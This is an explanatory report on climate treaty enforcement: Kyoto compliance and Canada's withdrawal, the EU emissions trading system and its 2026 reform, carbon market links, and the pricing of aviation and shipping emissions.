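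Kyoto's emission targets were legally binding, but the penalties for missing them were not. An amendment making the penalties binding would have helped only a little, because a government that expected to miss its target could have declined to ratify it.

### Canada's shortfall and withdrawal

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002 under a Liberal government and promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2008 emissions were about 24% above the 1990 level, partly because oil and gas production had grown. Stephen Harper, who had once called Kyoto a "socialist scheme", took office with his Conservatives in 2006 and did not try to meet the target.

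Morel and Shishlov put Canada's shortfall at 728 million tonnes for the five years, leaving forests and land use out of the account. Under the compliance rules, the deduction would have been:

728 million × 1.3 = about 946 million tonnes

Over the eight years of the second period, this comes to about 118 million tonnes a year. If Canada had accepted a second target of 690 million tonnes a year, its 2009 level of emissions, the deduction would have left it with 572 million, a cut of 17%. But Canada could have avoided any cut from its 2009 level by negotiating a target of 808 million, which the deduction would have reduced to 690 million.

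In December 2011, Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that the country would leave the Kyoto Protocol, which Article 27 allowed any party to do on one year's notice. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first commitment period ended. Experts had not yet reviewed Canada's final emissions inventory, and its 100 days for buying permits had not begun. Because Canada was no longer a party when the time came to compare emissions with allowances, the enforcement branch could not hold it to a target or deduct from its future allowances.

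Canada would not have faced the deduction even if it had stayed in the protocol, because it had said in 2010 that it would not accept a second target. By withdrawing, it avoided an official finding that it had broken its legal commitment.

Kent said that staying in the protocol would mean losing thousands of jobs or paying other countries $14 billion. The $14 billion estimate appears to assume that credits cost about $20 a tonne. By 2014 they sold for about 10 cents, and Morel and Shishlov calculate that Canada could have covered its shortfall for $70–80 million, around 0.5% of the government's figure. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Kent, who could not have known in 2011 how far prices would fall. A large new buyer would also have pushed prices up. But countries had until 2015 to complete their purchases, so Canada could have waited to see how prices changed.

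Because the price was low, cost alone probably does not explain the decision. Kent also objected that Kyoto did not limit the two largest emitters, China and the United States. Canada's economy is closely tied to the American one, and its government was reluctant to pay for permits when its main competitor did not.

Domestic law did not hold the Canadian government to the target either. In 2007 the opposition parties, which had a majority in Parliament, passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act to make Harper's government plan for compliance. The government later won a majority and repealed the act in 2012 as part of a long budget bill.

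### The second period

Japan treated its first target very differently. The second-largest emitter among the participating countries, after Russia, it bought permits throughout the period. By the end of 2013 it had acquired 226 million allowances and held 172 million project credits. But like Canada, Japan announced in 2010 that it would not take on a second target. It argued that a treaty without American or Chinese limits was neither fair nor effective. Russia and New Zealand also refused a second target.

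The three countries broke no rule by refusing new targets. They remained parties to Kyoto, but its targets bound only the countries that agreed to them, and only for one period at a time. Japan had spent money to comply with its earlier target and did not want to do so again. Russia's refusal meant that it could no longer issue joint implementation credits for new emission cuts, but by then those credits were selling for less than 50 cents a tonne.

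At Doha in December 2012, the remaining countries adopted an amendment with targets for 2013 to 2020. It covered 37 countries with less than 15% of the world's emissions. Together they promised to emit 18% less than in their base years, compared with 4% less in the first period. The pledges would still have let the group emit 5% more than it had in 2008–2010, because emissions in the former communist countries were still so low.

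The Doha conference tried to prevent a new surplus by limiting each country's allowances to its average emissions in 2008–2010. Ukraine had pledged a 24% cut from 1990, which would have let its emissions rise by 81% from their recent level. The new rule turned this into a 58% cut from 1990. Ukraine and Belarus objected, but the conference adopted the amendment anyway, and both countries then questioned whether they would take part. As they had since 1997, negotiators had trouble removing the former communist countries' surplus while keeping those countries in the treaty.

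Countries could also carry over up to 7 billion tonnes of unused allowances from the first period, though only for limited uses. European Union law was stricter than the treaty and required members to meet their 2020 target without the old surplus, so about 70% of the carried-over allowances might never be used.

The amendment could not take effect until three quarters of Kyoto's 192 parties, or 144, had accepted it. Most parties were developing countries without targets, which had no pressing reason to accept it. The total reached 144 in October 2020, and after the required 90 days the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the second period ended.

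The second set of targets was therefore not in force under international law for almost all of the eight years. The EU still had to meet its 20% target because it had written it into its own legislation in 2009. National and regional laws made targets binding when the treaty did not, but only where governments already wanted to act.

### Whether Kyoto reduced emissions

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examines the final emissions data and permit transfers for the first period. Only nine of the 36 countries emitted more than their targets allowed: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. All nine made up the difference with permits. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their joint target allowed.

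The surplus from the Soviet collapse accounts for 2.2 billion tonnes of that. Shishlov and colleagues also estimate that American and Canadian participation would have reduced the margin by 1 billion tonnes, and conclude that neither factor alone would have caused the group to miss its target. The two together probably would have. Using provisional data, Morel and Shishlov had earlier found that the group would have missed its target by about 1.2 billion tonnes a year if both countries had taken part and there had been no surplus. The financial crisis also helped the group meet its target, since developed countries' annual emissions fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009.

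This study of compliance cannot show what the 36 countries would have emitted without the protocol. According to Climate Strategies, an editorial published alongside it in the journal *Climate Policy* concluded that Kyoto had a substantial impact in the countries that stayed. Three statistical studies have tried to measure that impact, with different results.

| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
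| Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) | 40 countries, 1995–2007, with and without targets | Domestic emissions about 7% lower; carbon footprint unchanged |
| Almer and Winkler (2017) | Comparison of individual countries with a synthetic "twin" | Very little evidence of a reduction among the major emitters |
| Maamoun (2019) | Average effect across countries with targets, using a related method | Emissions about 7% lower than without Kyoto |

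Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, compared emissions inside a country with its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from making everything its people consume, including imports. Governments that were already planning to cut emissions may have been more willing to accept a target, so a simple comparison could credit Kyoto with cuts that would have happened anyway. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would commit to Kyoto, on the grounds that joining the court shows a general willingness to accept treaties but does not itself affect emissions. This is plausible, though countries that are more willing to join treaties may also have voters who care more about the environment.

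Committed countries cut their domestic emissions by about 7%, but their carbon footprints did not fall, and the ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. If this is right, Kyoto mostly moved emissions to countries without targets, as Hagel and the other senators had predicted in 1997. The data stop in 2007, before the first commitment period began, so they show only how countries prepared for it.

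Morel and Shishlov's figures give this finding some support. Between 1990 and 2011, carbon dioxide emissions from consumption rose by 5.9% in the participating countries outside the former communist bloc. But industrial output in those countries also grew, by 2.9% between 1990 and 2010, while industry's direct emissions fell by about a fifth because it emitted less for each unit of output. Some of that improvement may come from a shift towards cleaner products, with the dirtier ones made abroad, but the figures don't show how much.

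In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler used the synthetic control method. They compared each country that had a Kyoto target with a weighted average of countries that had none, choosing the weights so that the average closely matched the country's earlier emissions. If Kyoto worked, the country's emissions should later have fallen below that average. They found very little sign of this among the major emitters.

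Nada Maamoun's *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success* used a generalised version of the method, which estimates an average effect across all the countries with targets. That probably explains much of the disagreement. Recessions, cold winters and power-station closures can easily change one country's emissions by several percent, so an effect of 7% is hard to detect in individual countries but may be detectable in an average. The average can also hide large differences between countries, such as a few doing a lot and many doing nothing.

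If Kyoto moved production abroad, it would have raised emissions in the comparison countries, and both methods would overstate the treaty's effect in the countries with targets. Maamoun's 7% estimate is therefore compatible with Aichele and Felbermayr's finding that footprints did not change.

Kyoto probably reduced emissions modestly in the participating countries. Its effect on world emissions was probably smaller and may have been close to zero. Even a 7% cut with no leakage would have lowered world emissions by less than 2%, because the 36 countries produced only about a quarter of them. Global emissions grew by 37% between 1990 and 2010.

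It is also unclear how much of any reduction the treaty caused. The largest policy that governments adopted to meet their Kyoto targets was the EU's carbon market, which the EU approved in 2003, before anyone knew whether the protocol would take effect.

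## The EU emissions trading system

The European Union's emissions trading system (EU ETS) caps the total emissions of more than 10,000 power stations and factories in 30 countries, along with flights inside Europe and, since 2024, large ships. A company that emits more than its permits allow pays a fine and must still obtain the missing permits. No global climate treaty has a binding limit that can be enforced in this way. The EU could create one because its institutions could already outvote a reluctant government and its courts could already overrule one.

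### From a failed tax to a carbon market

The EU first tried a tax. In 1992 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a combined tax on energy and carbon. It would have started at the equivalent of $3 a barrel of oil and risen to $10 by 2000, provided the United States and Japan took similar measures. EU tax laws need the consent of every member government, and the United Kingdom refused on principle to let the EU set taxes. By the end of 1994 the governments had given up on a common tax.

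Emissions trading avoided the veto because it counted as environmental law, which the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can pass together. The Commission proposed a trading directive in 2001, the EU adopted it in October 2003, and the market opened in January 2005. The directive required governments to give away at least 95% of the permits in the first three years, so industry had less to object to than with a tax.

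The EU built the market largely to meet its Kyoto target. At Kyoto it had been sceptical of emissions trading, which the American negotiators wanted, but it left with a binding target and had no common tax to help meet it. The market's second phase ran from 2008 to 2012, the same years as Kyoto's first commitment period. The international commitment came before the regional law and provided it with a numerical target, a deadline and a method of counting emissions. The EU kept tightening its cap after 2012, even though Kyoto's second set of targets was not in force.

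Majority voting also allowed the EU to adopt a reform in 2015 that would make permits scarcer, despite opposition from Poland, which generated most of its electricity from coal. Poland asked the European Court of Justice to annul the reform, arguing that a measure that affected its energy supply so much needed a unanimous vote. The court dismissed the case in 2018, and the reform applied to Polish power stations as it did to others. Poland could have refused to ratify an amendment to the UN climate convention, but it could escape this reform only by leaving the EU, which would have harmed it far more than any climate rule.

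The system also gives governments a financial reason to stay in it. Since 2013 it has raised more than €270 billion, about three quarters of which has gone to member states, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). A tenth of the auctioned permits go to lower-income members as a form of solidarity. Poland objected to the reform but earns a great deal from the market.

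### The cap and the allowances

As under Kyoto, each allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. The cap is the number of allowances the EU issues for a year. It falls every year by a percentage called the linear reduction factor:

| Years | Annual reduction |
|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | About 1.7% |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% |
| From 2028 | 4.4% |

The percentage applies to a fixed baseline rather than the previous year's cap, so the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year and eventually reaches zero. One percentage point equals roughly 20 million tonnes, so the current factor removes about 85 million tonnes a year. The cap for 2030 is 62% below the covered sectors' 2005 emissions.

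Governments auction some allowances and give others away. Most power stations have had to buy theirs since 2013, because they can pass the cost on to customers and face little foreign competition. Factories that might lose business to countries with weaker climate rules still receive many of their allowances free. The number each factory receives depends on its output and on a benchmark based on the cleanest tenth of European plants that make the same product.

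### One factory's compliance year

Suppose that a glassworks makes 200,000 tonnes of glass in 2025, the benchmark is 0.4 allowances per tonne, and an allowance costs €80. The glassworks emits 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of glass, so it is less efficient than the benchmark.

1. During 2025 the works measures its fuel and raw materials according to a plan that the national regulator has approved. By 30 June it receives 200,000 × 0.4 = 80,000 free allowances.
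2. By 31 March 2026 it reports its 2025 emissions, 100,000 tonnes. An independent verifier has to confirm the figure first.
3. By 30 September 2026 it must surrender 100,000 allowances. It is 20,000 short and buys them for €1.6 million.

The works can reduce this bill by emitting less. If it could cut 10,000 tonnes at €50 a tonne, it would spend €500,000 and save €800,000. Its free allowances would not shrink, because they depend on how much glass it makes and on the benchmark. A cleaner works that emitted only 70,000 tonnes would have 10,000 allowances to sell.

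Now suppose the works surrenders only 95,000 allowances, 5,000 too few. The fine is €100 for each missing tonne, an amount the EU has raised with inflation since 2013. Ignoring inflation, the works pays €500,000. It must also make up the missing allowances the following year, which costs another €400,000 if the price has not changed. The total is €900,000, compared with €400,000 if it had bought the allowances on time. The regulator also publishes its name.

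The duty to make up the shortfall protects the cap. If the only penalty were a fine of €100 a tonne, companies would pay it whenever allowances cost more than that, and emissions could exceed the cap. Because a company still owes the missing allowances after paying the fine, breaking the rule always costs more than following it. Canada avoided a similar debt under Kyoto by refusing a second target and leaving the treaty, but a glassworks in the EU system can escape only by closing or moving abroad.

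### The surpluses

The rules for individual companies worked from early on, but the cap was at first too loose to matter. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, each government decided how many allowances its own industry would receive. With no verified emissions data, governments relied partly on forecasts from the companies that would get the allowances. Each government also had a reason to be generous to its own factories, which recreated the free-rider problem within the EU.

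In April 2006 the first verified emissions figures showed that companies had more allowances than they needed. The price fell from about €30 to less than half that within weeks. Companies could not save first-phase allowances for the second phase, so by the end of 2007 an allowance cost a few cents.

The Commission made most governments reduce their allocations for the second phase, and in 2013 a single EU-wide cap replaced the national ones. Meanwhile, the financial crisis had cut industrial output, and companies had used more than a billion credits from Kyoto's project mechanisms in place of allowances. By 2013 there were about 2 billion spare allowances, more than a year's worth of emissions. *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions* (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026) reports that the price stayed below €10 from January 2012 to January 2018.

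The EU's answer was the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. Each year the Commission counts the unused allowances in circulation. If there are too many, it withholds some from the next auctions and puts them in the reserve. If there are fewer than 400 million, it releases some. At the end of 2025 there were 1,023 million allowances in circulation. For a surplus of this size, the reserve takes everything above 833 million:

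1,023 million – 833 million = 190 million

Semenova reports in *190 million ETS allowances will be transferred to the market reserve* that these allowances stay out of the auctions from September 2026 to August 2027.

Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled allowances in the reserve above a certain level. The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026) puts the total removed at more than 3 billion. Under a fixed cap, if Germany closes a coal plant early, a factory elsewhere in Europe can use the plant's allowances to emit more, and total emissions stay the same. Economists call this the waterbed effect. Cancellation partly solves this problem, because when the reserve absorbs and cancels some of the unused allowances, part of Germany's cut lowers total emissions.

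Investors expected allowances to become scarce, and the price passed €100 for the first time in February 2023.

### Whether the system reduced emissions

Emissions from the covered power stations and factories halved between 2005 and 2024, while emissions from the rest of the EU economy fell by 17%. The system does not account for the whole difference, because some factories would have closed or become more efficient anyway, and separate subsidies helped wind and solar power replace coal. Researchers have therefore used two main methods to estimate what the covered plants would have emitted without the system.

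In *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* (2020), Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin compared whole sectors covered by the system with a weighted average of sectors outside it. They used a form of the synthetic control method, which Almer and Winkler had applied to Kyoto. The comparison assumes that no other shock hit industry harder than, say, housing or farming. The financial crisis and competition from China make that doubtful.

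The other approach compares individual plants or companies. The EU ETS covers a glassworks only if it can melt more than 20 tonnes a day, and a boiler plant only if its capacity exceeds 20 megawatts. Smaller plants in the same industry are exempt but face similar markets. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2023) used this difference to study France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom up to 2012. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues (2024) compared regulated and similar unregulated French manufacturers. Their data ran from 1996 to 2012 and, according to Mirova's *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, included trade flows and investment in pollution control as well as emissions.

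Bogachev and Venmans extended the four-country comparison to 2023. They matched each regulated plant with up to three unregulated plants in the same country that had similar emissions in 2003–2007, and compared how the two groups' emissions changed. For example, if emissions fell to 70% of their earlier level at regulated plants and to 85% at the matched plants, the estimated effect of the system would be an 18% cut, because 70 is 18% less than 85.

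| Study | Comparison | Period | Estimated cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer and Aklin | Sectors outside the system | 2005–2016 | 10% on average, 20–25% by 2016 |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | Similar plants in four countries | 2005–2012 | About 10% |
| Colmer and colleagues | Similar French manufacturers | 2005–2012 | 14–16% |
| Bogachev and Venmans | Similar plants in four countries | 2008–2012 | 12% |
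| | | 2013–2020 | 18% |
| | | 2021–2023 | 41% |

The figure for Colmer and colleagues comes from their published abstract; Bogachev and Venmans cite them as finding 8–12%. Other single-country studies disagree more widely, finding no reduction in Lithuania or the United Kingdom in the early years, but a cut of about 20% in Germany. In electricity, IÉSEG's *Has the European carbon market really reduced emissions from the electricity sector?* (2026) reports no net effect at first and significant reductions later. The evidence suggests a modest effect while allowances were cheap and plentiful, and a larger one since.

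It is uncertain how much larger the effect is. Bogachev and Venmans conclude that the system is "the most impactful climate policy in the world", because a 41% cut across all covered plants would be about 800 million tonnes a year. But the regulated plants in their matched sample averaged only 38,000 tonnes a year, compared with 140,000 for all regulated plants in the four countries' data. The 41% estimate is also based on three years that included the pandemic and the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 57%.

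Bogachev and Venmans think that, if anything, their estimates are too low. Larger plants in their sample made deeper cuts, and since about 2015 the four governments have introduced their own policies for the unregulated plants, which narrows the gap between the two groups. Those are good reasons to believe the system has a substantial effect, but they do not show that it has a larger effect than every other climate policy. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out several powerful greenhouse gases, is an obvious candidate for a larger effect. In the LSE's announcement of the paper, Venmans used the more careful phrase "arguably the most impactful".

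The studies found less carbon leakage than American senators had feared in 1997. Colmer and colleagues found no evidence that French manufacturers had moved dirty production to unregulated companies or countries. Research from the Grantham Research Institute, reported by Net Zero Investor, found that regulated companies' revenues were 15% higher between 2005 and 2014. One likely reason is that companies raised their prices to reflect the market value of allowances they had received free. But these results come from a period when carbon prices were low and free allowances were plentiful, so they cannot show what would happen at €80 or €100 a tonne with fewer free allowances.

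### The 2026 reform proposal

Under current rules, the cap would reach zero around 2040. On 17 July 2026, the Commission proposed slowing the cap's decline and giving industry free allowances for longer.

| | Present rules | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reduction, 2031–2035 | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Annual reduction, 2036–2040 | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Covered plants almost free of emissions | About 2039 | About 2048 |
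| End of free allowances for industries under the EU's carbon charge on imports | 2034 | 2038 |
| Foreign carbon credits | None | Possible from 2036, up to 2% |

The 2048 estimate comes from Agence Europe. At 20 million tonnes per percentage point, the slower decline alone would add roughly 1.4 billion allowances by 2040, and more in the following decade. *Q&A* (Dwyer, 2026) reports that WWF and other analysts put the extra emissions at around 2 billion tonnes.

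The European Commission argues that the present path goes further than EU law requires. The EU's 2040 target is a net cut of 90% from 1990 levels across the whole economy, which leaves room for some industrial emissions. The proposal would also require companies that receive free allowances to draw up an investment plan and spend an amount equal to the allowances' full value on cutting emissions in the EU. A new Industrial Decarbonisation Bank would provide €100 billion, and companies could use up to 250 million tonnes of permanent carbon removals, such as carbon dioxide captured from the air and stored underground.

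There was also a political reason. The law firm Linklaters describes intense pressure from member states at a time of high energy costs. Bogachev and Venmans, who do not doubt the system's value, consider political backlash its greatest threat. If a later majority repealed a strict cap, it would cut emissions less than a somewhat looser one that survived.

Environmental groups reply that the proposal rewards companies that delayed cutting emissions. The European Environmental Bureau says in *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* that a weaker carbon price penalises companies that invest in fossil-free production, and that the conditions on free allowances are too weak. If the 90% target stays fixed, transport, heating or farming must make further cuts to offset each extra tonne a steelworks emits, though emissions in those sectors have fallen much more slowly.

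The critics seem right about delay, because a company that invested early in response to the 2023 rules would now find its investment worth less. But the proposed reduction factor is higher than the market had expected. According to OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts*, traders had anticipated 3.4%, the figure that Peter Liese, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the reform, had recommended in March.

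Parts of the wider package have moved quickly. In April 2026 the Commission separately proposed to stop cancelling allowances in the reserve. Parliament and the national governments agreed on a compromise that keeps cancellation but lets the reserve hold 700 million allowances, up from 400 million. Parliament approved it on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The EU could later release up to 300 million allowances that it would otherwise have cancelled.

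On 22 October Parliament also voted 474 to 82 for more free allowances for 2026–2030, according to Votemap's *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030*. The Commission values its version of this measure at €6 billion. Parliament still had to negotiate the final text with the governments.

The main reform passed its first vote in Parliament on 7 December. Eunews' *Primo via libera dal Parlamento alla revisione dell'ETS* (2026) attributes the result to a deal between the centre-right European People's Party, the Socialists, the Greens and the Left. The reform is not yet law. Euronews' *EU carbon market reform survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) reports continuing disputes over how fast industry must pay and whether foreign credits should count.

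The EU can enforce its emissions cap against companies, but the cap does not bind the legislators who set it. A different majority could loosen it under the same voting rules that allowed the EU to overrule Poland.

### Links with other markets

The EU once hoped that its carbon market would expand beyond Europe. In 2009 the Commission called for a carbon market across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, by 2015, and for the big emerging economies to join by about 2020. It planned to do this by linking separate systems, so that companies in one could use allowances from another.

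Australia was the first big test of linking the EU system to another carbon market. Its Labor government introduced a carbon price in July 2012 and agreed with the European Commission that August to link the two systems. Australian companies would be able to use European allowances from 2015, and trade would run in both directions by 2018. Australia gave up its planned minimum price to allow the link. Tony Abbott then won the 2013 election on a promise to abolish the carbon price, and the Australian parliament repealed it in July 2014, a year before the link was due to start.

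The link with Switzerland succeeded, but slowly and on a small scale. Negotiations began in 2011, the two sides signed an agreement in 2017, and it took effect in January 2020. The Swiss system covered only about fifty industrial companies. Switzerland also had to bring its rules close to the EU's, partly by extending its system to flights. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein had joined the EU system itself in 2008, through a treaty that already applied much of EU law to them.

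The United Kingdom took part in the EU system from the start, but left it after Brexit and opened its own market in 2021. In May 2025 the UK and the EU agreed to work towards linking their markets. Five of the six partners in these cases were already closely tied to the EU's economy and used to adopting its rules. The sixth, Australia, dropped out after one election.

Linking two trading systems is difficult because each side must trust the other's future governments. Suppose country A has a strict cap and a price of €80, while country B has a loose cap and a price of €20. After they link, the price settles at €50 in both. Companies in A buy allowances from B, where emissions are cheaper to cut, and total emissions do not rise as long as both caps stay the same. But B's government can issue another 10 million allowances and sell them for about €500 million, while the world shares the damage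 from the extra emissions. Something similar happened with the surplus allowances of Russia and Ukraine under Kyoto. Country A can threaten to end the link, but it cannot overrule B's parliament.

Links between carbon markets can work when the governments trust each other. California and the Canadian province of Quebec have shared a carbon market since 2014. Ontario joined them in January 2018, but it elected a government opposed to carbon pricing that June and left within weeks.

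### Carbon markets that set their own limits

Other countries copied the EU's emissions trading system more readily than they joined its cap. The World Bank economists Song, Hochman and Timilsina count more than 35 emissions trading systems in operation. *The EU might weaken its landmark climate law* (Winters, 2026) traces the European system's influence from California to South Korea. A government that runs its own market keeps the auction revenue and can choose the carbon price its industry pays.

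A government can also decide whether to have a fixed cap at all. China opened the world's largest carbon market in 2021, at first for power stations only, and extended it to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. It now covers about 8 billion tonnes a year, around eight times as much as the power stations and factories in the EU system emit. So far, a plant's allowances have depended on its output. A coal plant entitled to 0.8 allowances per megawatt-hour receives 20% more allowances if it generates 20% more electricity. Such a market makes inefficient plants pay, but it does not limit total emissions. China's government plans to introduce absolute caps in some industries from 2027.

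China enforces the rules of its emissions trading system. Since 2024, a company that surrenders too few allowances has faced a fine of five to ten times the market value of the shortfall, which is harsher than the EU's penalty. But the system has no fixed cap on total emissions, and no other country can require China to adopt one.

The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2025* counted 80 carbon taxes and trading systems, which covered about 28% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. China's market accounts for roughly half of the covered emissions. The power stations and factories under the EU's cap emitted about 1 billion tonnes in 2024, or about 2% of the world total.

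## Attempts to price aviation, shipping and trade emissions worldwide

When a foreign plane lands in Frankfurt or a foreign ship docks in Rotterdam, the EU can make its operator follow EU rules. It can also set conditions on imported steel. A bloc with its own carbon price can therefore charge for some emissions outside its territory, and might use that power to push other governments towards a global rule.

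The EU charged foreign airlines for their emissions in 2012, backed down within a year and got a much weaker global scheme. Governments drafted a binding worldwide charge on shipping emissions but have twice failed to adopt it. The EU's carbon charge on imports is in force and has probably encouraged a few countries to price carbon themselves.

Emissions from international flights and shipping were a gap in the climate treaties from the start. The Kyoto Protocol left them out of national targets and required developed countries to address them through two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO).

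### Foreign airlines in the EU market

By 2008 ICAO had discussed aviation emissions for a decade without agreeing on a charge. The EU then passed a law that brought aviation into its emissions trading system from 1 January 2012. Any airline that used an EU airport had to surrender allowances for the whole flight, including the part over the Atlantic or Siberia. The law allowed the EU to exempt arriving flights from a country that took equivalent measures, which gave other governments a reason to act.

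American Airlines, Continental, United and their trade association challenged the EU law requiring airlines to surrender emissions allowances in a British court, which referred the case to the European Court of Justice. The airlines argued that the EU was regulating foreign airspace and imposing a fuel tax that aviation agreements prohibited. On 21 December 2011 the court rejected both arguments. It held that the law applied only when airlines chose to fly to or from an EU airport, where the EU has full jurisdiction, and that the EU could count emissions from the rest of the journey. It also held that the requirement was not a fuel tax, because an airline's cost depended on the market price of allowances and on how many it received free.

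Allowances sold for less than €10 and airlines received most of theirs free, so the cost was at most a few euros per passenger on a return transatlantic flight. Other governments objected mainly to the EU setting the rule for them.

China forbade its airlines to take part without government permission, and Airbus's parent company said Beijing was holding up aircraft orders worth billions of dollars. India also told its airlines not to comply. In February 2012 more than 20 countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States, met in Moscow and listed possible countermeasures. Airbus and several European airlines then asked the British, French, German and Spanish governments to prevent a trade conflict.

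In November 2012 the European Commission proposed to "stop the clock" on flights to and from countries outside Europe, to give ICAO time to agree on a global measure. Two weeks later, President Obama signed a law that told the transportation secretary to bar American airlines from the EU scheme if he judged this to be in the public interest. The secretary never had to use the power. The EU has since extended the suspension several times, while continuing to charge for flights within Europe.

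The EU had won in court, but the ruling did not protect it from retaliation. To enforce its rule, the EU would have had to fine or ground foreign airlines, which would have made retaliation more likely.

### CORSIA

In October 2013, less than a year after the EU's retreat, ICAO's members agreed to design a global measure. In 2016 they adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). The EU had threatened to charge long-haul flights again if ICAO made no progress, so its law probably sped up the agreement.

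CORSIA lets aviation emissions grow if airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere, such as through forestry or cleaner cooking stoves.

| | EU system, flights within Europe | CORSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions an airline must cover | All | A share, based on how far the sector exceeds 85% of its 2019 emissions |
| How it covers them | Allowances under a falling cap | Credits from projects outside aviation |
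| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary for countries until 2027, then compulsory for most |
| Penalty | A fine, and the airline still owes the allowances | Each government decides |

If a flight emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the airline needs 100 allowances under the EU system, which has given airlines almost no free allowances since 2026. At €80 each, they cost €8,000, or about $9,100. Under CORSIA, the airline needs 15 credits for the same flight if 15% of the sector's emissions are above the baseline. Carbon Brief reported in April 2025 that a $380 charge would be about 20 times the price of a CORSIA credit at the time, which implies a price of about $19. At that price, the 15 credits would cost $285, roughly a thirtieth of the cost under the EU system.

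Even this comparison may make CORSIA look better than it is. EU allowances come out of a fixed total, while some offset credits, like some of Kyoto's project credits, pay for cuts that would have happened anyway. China, India, Brazil and Russia also stayed out of CORSIA's voluntary stage.

CORSIA also gave opponents of regional charges a new argument. In 2019 ICAO's members declared it the only global market-based measure for international aviation, to avoid a patchwork of national and regional schemes. The EU does not accept that the declaration rules out its own charge.

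In July 2026 the European Commission proposed charging for some long-haul flights again, as part of a wider carbon market reform. Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) reports that the system would cover departing international flights to destinations within 5,000 kilometres of the EU's centre. It would also cover all business jet flights into and out of the EU.

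Frankfurt is close to that centre. Dubai is within the limit from there, but New York, Delhi and Beijing are outside it. The proposal would therefore not cover direct flights to the United States, India and China, the three countries whose resistance mattered most in 2012. It would also not charge commercial flights arriving in the EU.

### The Net-Zero Framework for shipping

Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) unanimously set a goal of net-zero emissions from international shipping "by or around" 2050. The goal was not legally binding, so they began to negotiate binding rules.

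Pacific island states wanted a levy on every tonne that ships emit. More than 60 countries supported some form of levy, and so did the International Chamber of Shipping, whose members' ships make up most of the commercial fleet. But Carbon Brief notes that the shipowners had $20 a tonne in mind, the EU $100 and the Pacific islands at least $150. China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa preferred a fuel standard with tradable credits, and argued that a levy would hurt developing countries' exports and raise food prices. Singapore proposed a compromise that became the Net-Zero Framework.

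The framework has three linked parts, which would apply to ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage:

- **A fuel standard.** It limits the greenhouse gases a ship emits for each unit of energy it uses, counting those from producing the fuel. The average is now 93.3 grams per megajoule.
- **A two-tier charge.** Each year has an easier and a harder target. In 2028 they are 4% and 17% below normal fuel, and by 2035 they reach 30% and 43%. A ship pays $100 for each tonne between the two targets and $380 for each tonne above the easier one.
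- **A fund.** It receives the payments, rewards ships that use very clean fuels and helps developing countries with the transition.

Suppose a ship running on average fuel emits 100,000 tonnes in 2028. It misses the easier target by 4,000 tonnes, which cost $380 each, or $1.52 million. A further 13,000 tonnes lie between the two targets and cost $100 each, or $1.3 million. The ship pays nothing for the other 83,000 tonnes. Its total bill is $2.82 million, or about $28 for every tonne it emits, far less than either price. It could lower the bill by buying surplus credits from a cleaner ship to cover the first 4,000 tonnes.

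Researchers at University College London estimated that the charge would raise $11–12 billion a year at first, but would cut shipping emissions to only 10% below their 2008 level by 2030. The IMO's strategy calls for a cut of at least 20% by then. Still, the framework would have given an entire global industry a binding standard and a carbon price, which no climate treaty has done.

The IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16 on 11 April 2025, after Saudi Arabia forced a vote. The United States had walked out earlier that week, calling the proposed charges "blatantly unfair". The EU, China, India and Brazil voted in favour, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates voted against. Most sources report 24 or 25 abstentions, including those of Pacific states that thought the text was too weak.

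### How the rules would reach ships of nearly every flag

A shipowner can register a ship in almost any country, and many choose Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands. If only the country of registration enforced a carbon charge, owners could avoid it by registering their ships elsewhere. The framework would have been hard to escape because it belongs to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL).

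The framework is an amendment to Annex VI of MARPOL, which has 108 parties with 97% of the world's merchant tonnage. IMO explains how such an amendment becomes law:

1. Two thirds of the parties that vote must adopt it. Abstentions do not count.
2. The parties then have at least ten months to object. Unless a third of them do so, or parties with half of the world's tonnage, the amendment counts as accepted.
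3. It takes effect six months later for every party except those that formally objected.

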